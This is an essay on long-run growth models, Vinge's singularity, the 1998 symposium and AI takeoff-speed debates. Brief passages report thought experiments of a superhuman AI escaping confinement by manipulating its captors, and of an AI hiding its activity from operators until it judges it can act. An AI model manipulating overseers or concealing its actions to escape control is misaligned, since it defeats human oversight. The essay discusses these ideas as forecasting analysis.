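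This matters for the hunting mode because growth from 10,000 people to half a million, and then to about four million in 10,000 BC, is steady, with a doubling every 220,000 to 250,000 years. If the middle figure were 9.7 million instead of half a million, population would have fallen over the next 740,000 years, and no single exponential could describe the period. Roodman does not think the larger figure is right either. He went back to the 1960 estimates, which Hanson had discarded, because he thought nobody had clearly improved on them.

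De Long's series is doubtful in later periods too. He took the relationship between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when people were escaping Malthusian conditions, and applied it to the millennia before they had escaped them. For the thousand years after AD 1, his method gives a rise in income per head from $404 to $494. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall, from $467 to $453. De Long also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied products, though quality had surely improved before 1800 as well.

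Hanson reports how closely his curves fit but does not explicitly model the errors. The largest errors come in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring data points are not independent evidence. Without a model of these fluctuations, it is hard to say whether a given acceleration marks a new mode or just a few centuries of unusually fast growth.

### Steps or a smooth curve

Many people who study long-run growth see one continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. They usually explain it by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, which raise output and so support more people. In its general form, the growth rate of output $y$ is

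$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B},$$

where $s$ is now a constant that sets the overall pace. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. If $B$ is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and $y$ becomes infinite on a finite date. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population in 1960 and got Friday, 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output.

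Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. This gave him the error model that Hanson's paper lacks. He fitted it to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. (The paper dates from June 2020 but did not reach a preprint server until May 2026.) A $B$ of 0.55 means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the roughly 41 years after 2019. Roodman's median date for world product becoming infinite is earlier, 2047, because his model predicts faster growth than this for an economy as large as today's.

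His result is much less sensitive than Hanson's to mistakes about the distant past. When he changed the ancient figures by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. Changes to the modern data can matter more. When he used De Long's series and ended the data in 2000, he got a median of 2022.

Roodman also used the error model to show where his own curve fails. In his less technical account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, he fits the model to data up to each date and compares the next figure with the range it predicts. World product in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of that range. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though the model by then includes the earlier growth. Since 1990 every figure has been unusually low. If growth were one smooth acceleration with independent shocks, three very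 high results in a row followed by a run of low ones would be unlikely. A sequence of growth modes explains this pattern better, since growth within a mode is supposed to be steady.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) dates the end of the smooth acceleration to 1960. Until then, doubling times on the blog's graph fall in a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. The feedback loop between output, population and ideas could explain the break. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so extra output no longer leads to more people, and so to more ideas, as it once did.

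In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel asked whether there had been a smooth acceleration even before that. He examined the claim, which he traced to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. This corresponds to a $B$ of 1. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 gave a range for $B$ of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He put little weight on this result because he considered the data too poor to settle the question. Roodman objected that the important question was whether $B$ is above zero, and Garfinkel agreed.

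Defenders of the smooth curve argue that growth before industry was not constant. World product grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied about 13,000-fold by AD 1, and the four million people alive at the start would have become more than 50 billion. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point, but this is consistent with Hanson's account, in which the growth rate stepped up when farming took over from hunting around 5000 BC.

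Garfinkel leaned towards a version of the stepwise view, but without Hanson's exponential growth modes. He thought foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that one equation was unlikely to cover them all, and that growth within each era may have been irregular, below some rough ceiling. If so, past jumps are evidence that growth can change a great deal, but they are little help in predicting the size or date of the next change. Others give the smooth curve more credit. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long acceleration or the recent stagnation.

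Roodman's more theoretical objection to steps was that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present at the start of the series. Hanson's series starts two million years ago. An industrial sector that doubles every 15 years would have been about $10^{40{,}000}$ times smaller then than in 1900, too small to describe anything real. Hanson's paper contains a partial answer. He suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, so an industrial sector could begin at a definite date. But he offers no theory that predicts the required size.

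Very fast growth is possible whether history follows steps or a smooth curve. If modes kept following each other at Hanson's ratios, output would also approach infinity within a finite time, although Hanson expected physical limits to intervene within a few decades. Roodman did not believe in infinite output either, and took it as a sign that an economy whose growth feeds on itself is unstable and could also collapse. When he simulated such an economy with natural resources that production depletes, output took off and then fell to zero. The two accounts differ most on what steady growth implies. If growth follows a smooth curve, every decade without acceleration is evidence that the process has stopped, whereas in Hanson's account such a decade is almost no evidence either way, because a new mode stays hidden until shortly before it takes over.

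Hanson later looked for support in archaeology in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that foraging should be one long mode, with no burst of creativity 50,000 years ago, and that growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites reports of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. He also restates his forecast as a change within five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

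In the post he treats all the transitions as about equally sudden, relative to the pace of the economy before them. The two earlier ones each lasted between a third and a half of the old doubling time, and at a third of today's 15-year doubling time, the next would last five years. But his CES fit from 2000 has farming taking over in a few thousand years, not 95,000, and he emphasised then how much sharper that transition was than the industrial one. The new finds are evidence against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but they are also what a smooth acceleration would produce, so they do little to show that history moves in steps.

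## Vinge's singularity and the 1998 symposium

Hanson could make a numerical estimate of the next jump in growth because he assumed it would resemble earlier ones. Vernor Vinge expected a change caused by the creation of minds better than ours, and thought its closest precedent was the appearance of human beings. If he was right, the growth rates of farming and industry would be a poor guide to it. Hanson thought people often talked about Vinge's idea but rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it, so he organised the 1998 symposium to make them try.

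### The 1993 argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) first compares how quickly animals, people and machines solve problems. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. People can try out ideas in their heads first. Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster, and that a machine that ran such trials at much higher speed would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

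Such a machine could also design its successor, as Good had argued in 1965. Vinge saw no reason why each generation shouldn't produce the next one faster. He thought this runaway progress would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. It might surprise even the researchers who set it off, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

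Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which mattered for three of his four routes: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", and links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman. In the fourth, biologists improve the human brain. He thought linking people to computers was very likely easier than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

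Estimates of how much hardware a mind needs varied widely. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected the brain was up to ten billion times more powerful. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the smaller gap would take 20 years and closing the larger one 66. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was right, the singularity might never come. In that scenario, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware would stop improving, and people would enjoy a golden age without further progress.

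But Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also doubted that people could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors, and over several years the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would lead to escape.

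Vinge called this kind of mind, which thinks like a human but faster, weakly superhuman. Hanson's faster uploads would qualify. A strongly superhuman mind would be of a better kind, and Vinge thought this idea was a more useful guide to what would come after the singularity. He doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. At the end of the essay, Vinge guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds, and so might not apply to such beings.

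In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use. A time traveller could bring Mark Twain to 1997 and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish would never understand it.

Vinge contrasted this runaway with a "soft takeoff", a slower transition that he put at "about a century", as quoted in Hanson's comment. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge 2005), he defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with no agreed beginning or end. He told Orban in a 2008 interview, included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that a hard takeoff might take about a hundred hours, which he found very scary but less implausible than most of his friends did. By the 2005 definition, Hanson's forecast of a five-year change to an economy that doubles every month would be a soft takeoff, even though it would be faster than anything in economic history.

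### Who took part

Of Hanson's 34 invitees, who included himself, thirteen wrote comments: Hanson, Bostrom, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky; the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin; the writer Damien Broderick; the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen; and Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. The economists Varian and De Long did not contribute.

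In 2013 *The Transhumanist Reader*, which More edited with Natasha Vita-More, reprinted part of Hanson's symposium. The book includes comments by eight of the thirteen commentators and omits those by Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. One of the omitted comments was the only one in the symposium that made bolder claims than Vinge's essay.

In his replies, Vinge said that most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. The commentators mostly accepted that it could be done, and argued about how fast the change would be and how much anyone could foresee.

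### Whether smarter minds would keep speeding up

In his comment, Hanson accepted that uploads would probably explore new kinds of minds within a century, and that easy improvements to them could bring spurts of growth. Removing the biological limits on human reproduction could also bring such spurts. He rejected the claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter minds faster and faster.

He asked readers to imagine an engineer who redesigns herself to be 1% smarter, then does it again. If the task never gets harder, her intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. Hanson gave no formula, but the disagreement is easy to write as one. Let $I$ be her intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose the next 1% improvement takes $I^d$ times as much thought as the first. Her intelligence then grows at the rate

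$$\frac{1}{I}\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{1-d}.$$

If the first improvement takes a month, $k$ is about 0.01 a month. When $d$ is 0, meaning the task stays equally hard, her intelligence reaches infinity after 100 months. When $d$ is 1, she is 2.7 times as smart after 100 months and keeps improving at a steady 1% a month. When $d$ is 2, she is only twice as smart after 100 months, and the next doubling takes another 200.

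Hanson's evidence suggests a $d$ of about 1 or more. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but at a steady pace. Computers had been making engineers much more capable for decades, yet chips had not improved faster, because they had become harder to design.

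The chip example is the most relevant, because in the others nobody was redesigning the mind that did the work. Sullivan made a similar point on the mailing list. He doubted that engineers could build current chips without the previous generation, so the loop that was supposed to cause an explosion was already running and had produced steady exponential growth. But people still did much of the thinking in chip design, so the record doesn't show what would happen if machines did all of it.

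Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher growth rate. If faster thinking raised world product by 30% once, the gain would equal about six years of growth at 4.3%, but the economy would then go back to growing at 4.3%. A runaway requires each gain to cause the next. Hanson conceded that a larger economy might grow faster, so a gain in intelligence could have some lasting effect. He argued that growth had been speeding up in this way for thousands of years, which gave no reason to expect more than the usual acceleration. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the smooth curves that others have fitted to long-run growth reach infinity within this century.

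Chislenko doubted that there would be a single moment of change. He pointed out that people tend to extrapolate whichever trend is about to peak: first population, then energy use, then space travel, then computing. As an example of extrapolation, he described working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He added that if engineers could imitate only an insect's mind, a million times more computing power would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

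### Money, partners and experiments

More had no doubt human-level AI would arrive, but he questioned whether much smarter machines would quickly follow. People already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and all their work on the mind had not produced a smarter mind. A fast AI might do the work of a large research team, but it would still need better ideas about intelligence and have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought major improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

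He was even more sceptical that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. To achieve anything beyond thinking, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at their pace, though it would speed up the economy a little. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More concluded that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

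More said the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or a few would make little difference, but millions working together could bring very fast progress. He added that a superintelligence could make physical changes much sooner in a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology.

His argument works best for a single machine among human institutions. Investors would copy Hanson's uploads until they outnumbered people, so most of an upload's partners would be other uploads thinking at similar speeds. Uploads would still have to wait for chemical reactions, factory construction and decisions by human officials. In a shorter comment, Benford thought such obstacles would hold back even beings who had surpassed humanity, because they would still need humans for power and physical safety. Vinge answered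 that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

### How much anyone could foresee

Bostrom noticed that people used "singularity" for three separate claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, as Bostrom was inclined to do. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, there would be no point in trying to make it go well.

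Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would send colonists outwards in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour, though he suspected there would be only one. He thought a superintelligence's goals would be the most important thing to know about it, because it would be powerful enough to achieve them. Unless its makers made a serious mistake, it would have the goals they gave it, and intelligence alone would not lead it to replace them with nobler ones. He thought forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people might hold when it was created and ask what kind of world each set of values would favour.

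These forecasts would be quite abstract. Someone might know that a superintelligence's goal was to maximize pleasure in the universe but be unable to work out what that universe would look like. The forecasts would also be only as reliable as the assumption that the makers succeed in giving the machine their intended goals, and Bostrom did not estimate how likely that was.

Nielsen thought prediction required only that some futures be more probable than others. Before the 1996 American election nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very probably would. Physics and mathematics can rule out some futures in the same way. Relativity suggests that no machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s, so even a complete theory of physics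 may hold surprising limits that nobody has worked out. Nielsen also named a problem in computer science that he said no classical or quantum computer could solve efficiently. (For quantum computers, this depends on an assumption that most researchers accept but nobody has proved.)

Nielsen conceded that such limits were arguably "not so interesting". He was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics or the economy after such a change, the subjects of Hanson's forecasts. He also doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily take over. He noted that Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly need different things.

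Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison. Goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, and he did not think a similar gap necessarily separated us from cleverer minds. People have a general language and general theories of mind and computation, and they had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups also manage systems too complicated for any one member to understand. He therefore expected our view of the future to fade gradually into fog rather than end at a wall.

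Hal Finney, who was invited but did not submit a comment, defended a more modest version on the mailing list. A selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) begins with Finney's argument that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid us, and lice and cockroaches live successfully on or near us. Humans might likewise get a few simple things right about far superior minds. Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be one of those things.

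His argument is more useful to Hanson than the one about abstract thought. Hanson's wage forecast assumes only that uploads compete and that copies are cheap, so it doesn't require anyone to understand what an upload is thinking. If superhuman minds stopped competing, or merged as Vinge imagined, the forecast could fail even if people understood those minds fairly well.

### Whether followers could keep up with leaders

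Sandberg asked who would have the new technology. If inventions make further inventions easier and stay with the people who made them, a small lead could become enormous. But technology spreads through trade, publication and imitation, and he thought the outcome depended on whether it spread faster than the leaders advanced.

A simple model shows what he meant. Suppose the leaders' technology grows at a rate $g$, and each year the followers close a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap. In the long run, the followers' level relative to the leaders' is

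$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + g}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 10% and the leaders improve by 4% a year, followers settle at 71% of the leaders' level. If the leaders improve by 45% a year, followers fall to 18%. To stay at 71%, they would have to learn about eleven times as fast as before.

Sandberg had some evidence that technology was spreading faster. In the 1980s, when only the rich owned mobile phones, Swedes nicknamed the device "yuppie-nalle", the yuppie's teddy bear, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. He also noted that advanced groups gain from trading with less advanced ones, and that growing specialisation makes it hard for a small group to lead in every field. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

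Sandberg set demanding conditions for one group to dominate everyone through a single technology. Its rivals must be unable to stop the technology or hide from it. The group must be far enough ahead to detect and prevent competing projects, and willing to use its power even if desperate opponents strike back. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not prevent others from developing them. Sandberg thought superintelligence would also emerge from years of shared research and competing prototypes. This argument depends partly on the dispute about speed, because a faster runaway would leave rivals less time to copy the leader. He recognised that better minds could speed up both invention and imitation, and did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

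### What Vinge conceded

Before replying to anyone in detail, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence looked possible within a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He agreed with McCluskey that "singularity" wrongly suggested something would become infinite, and said he liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence".

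Vinge told Hanson he had no "killer argument" against the view that people could understand higher minds in general terms. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that such minds were unknowable. But over the previous five or ten years, he had found it increasingly plausible to take a more level-headed view, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no larger than a human's, and processes outside its awareness would supply extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to analyse the world after the singularity. Vinge did not quite do so, but said he enjoyed such speculation and that in a soft takeoff it would be a matter of life and death.

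Brin had placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for salvation through knowledge, from Marxism to nuclear power too cheap to meter, though he still thought a singularity was likely. Vinge admitted that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. Yudkowsky's comment strongly appealed to him, but he was wary of it because many successful ideologies have claimed that their goal is both good and inevitable.

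Vinge conceded less on speed. He repeated his comparison of natural selection, human thought and computer simulation, and told More that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He also described how the whole forecast might fail. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would then add only a fixed amount of effectiveness, and large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, but he suggested a way to tell which outcome was coming. He would bet on stagnation if engineers kept writing deterministic programs, but he thought a singularity was likely if the most powerful systems of the following ten or fifteen years were best described in biological terms.

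### The dispute over timing

The open discussion quickly narrowed the disagreement. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message of 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the milder wording was hard to object to. He now saw timing as the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that our descendants might become superhuman and very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and a comparable change within a few years after that.

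Hanson interpreted Vinge's analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors involved get faster, and raised two problems with it. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, processors had become vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress.

Finney replied that many things affect progress, so faster processors might still matter. Computers might have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to have much effect so far. If trends continued, that share would pass one half within a few decades. Finney thought problem-solving ability might then grow roughly in line with computing power, provided machines' methods became as good as ours.

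These are good answers to both of Hanson's objections, but Hanson pointed out that they do not lead to change as fast as Vinge predicted. If computing power kept growing at its existing rate and determined everything else, the economy would double about every two years, close to the 18 months in the growth model Hanson announced three weeks later. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but much too slow for a change that takes days or months.

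Yudkowsky argued for the greater speed. In his symposium comment he had written that a self-improving AI might complete its transformation in a fraction of a second, and that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. In *Singularity Analysis*, a longer follow-up, he explained that the comment had a limit of 1,500 words. On the list, Hanson took up an argument from one of Yudkowsky's other essays. If researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

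$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

after which computing power is infinite.

Hanson called this the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but thought it conflicted with the historical record. If the pace of chip improvement depended on all human thought, chips should have improved faster as the world's population tripled after 1930. If it depended on the number of hardware researchers, having twice as many next year should halve the time to the next hardware doubling, which he found hard to believe. He asked whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers, but none of the selected replies supplied any.

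Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration of feedback, not as a forecast. He agreed that nothing justified continuing it to infinity, but said it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing, and better thinking, as opposed to faster thinking. He claimed that, given hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years. He expected the singularity between an hour and a year later, an estimate that rested on his own authority and gave Hanson very little to check.

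Hanson had wanted Vinge to defend the timing. By 11 September, he had written that if Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, he would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky replied that day that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis from Yudkowsky should count too. Five days later, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, restated his two claims and said that they did not specify what the world would be like afterwards. He also ranked the possibilities as he saw them that week. The first was a very hard takeoff in a network of many small, connected computers, and the second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

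Hanson gave up, replying "O.K. Uncle". He complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about the speed of change. Vinge's opinions hardly changed in later years. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge still thought a sudden, AI-driven singularity within decades was the most likely outcome.

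In a reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the question of speed was so hard to settle. He considered arguments about how a particular AI design would behave to be about real things, but he thought trading analogies would never resolve anything. In terms of the 1% engineer, they needed to know how quickly improvements become harder for a machine that improves itself. Nobody had such a machine to measure in 1998, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were still debating the question ten years later.

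## One runaway project or economy-wide acceleration

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument, this time over whether the gains from self-improvement would stay with the team that made them or spread to everyone else. Sandberg had raised this question at the symposium. Yudkowsky expected one team to pull far ahead, while Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, leaving the first team as one rich company among many.

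### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly in posts on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley also record a second, live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. A free ebook of more than 700 pages by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects most of this material. "Foom" became the usual nickname for a local runaway.

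Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which tells investors that its tools are so good at improving one another that, after a few years of secret work, it could take over much of the world's industry. He asked what evidence should persuade someone to invest. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s in the hope that better tools would help them make still better tools. Their ideas spread through the computer industry, but the team never dominated it. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because it ran through human brains that his tools left unchanged, whereas a program that rewrites its own design improves its ability to make further improvements.

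Hanson based his case for a shared acceleration partly on his growth modes. No single farm or factory had taken over the world during earlier jumps in growth, because knowledge leaked out through trade, migration and imitation. He also thought that intelligence consists of many modest tricks and a lot of knowledge, so no one insight would give a team a decisive lead. Early AI projects might use incompatible designs, but he expected them to settle on common standards and then trade parts. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to fit part of one mind into another, and expected a few deep insights about design to matter more than accumulated knowledge.

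Yudkowsky often compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and did so again in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron in 22,000 is left. At 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A tiny change in design can therefore change the outcome enormously. But it doesn't follow that only one team would benefit. If several teams are at 0.999, the others may pass 1 soon after the first does, and the result depends on how far the leader gets in the meantime.

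### How large a single advance can be

Hanson (2023) maintains his position in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, arguing that a runaway project needs a technology with three unusual properties. It must arrive as one large advance, improve abilities broadly, and stay secret within one project for a long time. If one technology in ten had each property, and the three were independent, only one in a thousand would have them all. But they may not be independent, because a better method of general reasoning would almost by definition improve abilities broadly, and its owner would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

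Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky (2013) had tried to make the disagreement more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much ability a given amount of thought adds as a mind improves, then say which curves it believed history had already ruled out. The curve describes the same quantity as the exponent $d$ for the engineer who keeps making herself 1% smarter. Yudkowsky looked for evidence about it in human evolution and chess programs.

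The growth of the human brain was one of Yudkowsky's main examples. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so natural selection should enlarge them only as long as the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. If brain design had stayed the same and returns had diminished, brains would have stopped growing. They kept growing, which he interpreted as evidence that the marginal return to brain size was rising, presumably because each improvement in wiring made additional brain tissue more useful.

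Hanson interprets the same history differently. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says research suggests that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear change in its architecture. He adds that he could change his mind if he saw evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, or other examples of a single innovation that greatly improved a system.

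Whatever role biology played, people took tens of thousands of years to get from stone tools to spacecraft, and they did it by sharing what they learned. That part of the record favours Hanson. Yudkowsky also seems right that a fairly small genetic change can open up a huge range of new skills, which is a reason to doubt that a slightly worse AI will always be only slightly less useful.

### Christiano's test

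Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, centred his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* on that doubt. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. By his test, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

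An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, more than four times Hanson's figure for an economy without machine intelligence. A "slow" takeoff would therefore bring by far the fastest growth in world history.

Christiano's reason for expecting it is that AI should overtake people at about the moment when it is as productive as they are. When he debated the essay in 2021, he asked why AI would overtake humans when its capability doubles every ten seconds if it could already have done so when doubling took a year. He expected AI's impact to be doubling about once a year at the crossover. To see what this implies, suppose the rest of the economy doubles every 15 years and AI's part doubles every $d$ years. If $t$ is the time in years since the two parts were equal, output is

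$$Y(t) = 2^{t/15} + 2^{t/d}.$$

With $d = 1$, the first four-year doubling starts when AI supplies about 5% of output and ends about five months before AI supplies half. In this simple model, the takeoff counts as slow if $d$ is at least about seven months.

The table applies the test to several views, using this formula and the growth rates that each author gives.

| View | Growth in the four years before output first doubles in a year | Slow by the test? |
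|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2021: 5% a year, then a sudden end | 22% | no |
| Hanson's next growth mode, doubling monthly, added to today's economy | 20% | no |
| The same mode, with the growth rate rising by an equal factor each year for five years | 53% | no |
| AI's part of the economy doubles yearly | a four-year doubling occurs, but output never quite doubles in a year | yes |
| Hanson's 1998 growth model, settling at 45% | as above | yes |
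| Roodman's smooth curve | output more than quadruples | yes |

Hanson's two methods give opposite answers, and his fastest forecast gets almost the same score as Yudkowsky's. The test measures how suddenly growth speeds up, so one company could take over the world slowly enough to pass the test. It cannot show whether one project or a million firms caused the change, which was the main question in the 2008 debate.

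Yudkowsky rejected the test for other reasons. He told Christiano he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come first, if a machine consuming the solar system in a few days counts as doubling world output. Until then, he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep growth near its trend. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly affect output if approval still took years. He also thought a small technical difference could produce a large change in behaviour. An AI able to hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, whereas one certain it could hide everything might act.

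Christiano answered that if some system could run away in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. This is a strong reply as long as people use each system when it becomes available. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

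Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find an earlier event they could bet on. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. Christiano also expected the income from OpenAI's coding model Codex to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, while Yudkowsky was more open to jumps. AI companies' revenue has since roughly tripled each year, with some outliers. This fairly steady growth fits Christiano's view, although he guessed too low a growth rate for Codex if its income has grown like the industry's.

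Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had already refuted Hanson, who had expected progress to be smooth and specific to each field. GPT-3 counts against Hanson's expectation that each skill would need its own store of knowledge, because training on text gave the model many skills at once. It is much weaker evidence about whether one project would keep such an advance to itself.

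### What later writers took from Hanson

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander writes that the "gradualist torch" passed from Hanson to Christiano, whose essay revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones. (He also reports that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.) Yudkowsky likewise thought Christiano's essay resembled Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. But the two arguments differ in an important way, because Christiano describes a continuously accelerating, hyperbolic curve, whereas Hanson expects steady growth with rare jumps. Without a statement from Christiano that he took the idea from Hanson, it is safer to call their arguments parallel.

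The origin of Tom Davidson's work is better documented. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published his model of how long it would take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. In the acknowledgements of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson credits Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas and thanks Christiano and Yudkowsky for feedback.

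### A feedback loop in software alone

Davidson's 2023 model allows for growth in both computing power and software. He and his co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation, later asked whether software could keep accelerating without more chips. This version of the question is closest to Yudkowsky's, since a single company could improve its software much faster than anyone could build factories.

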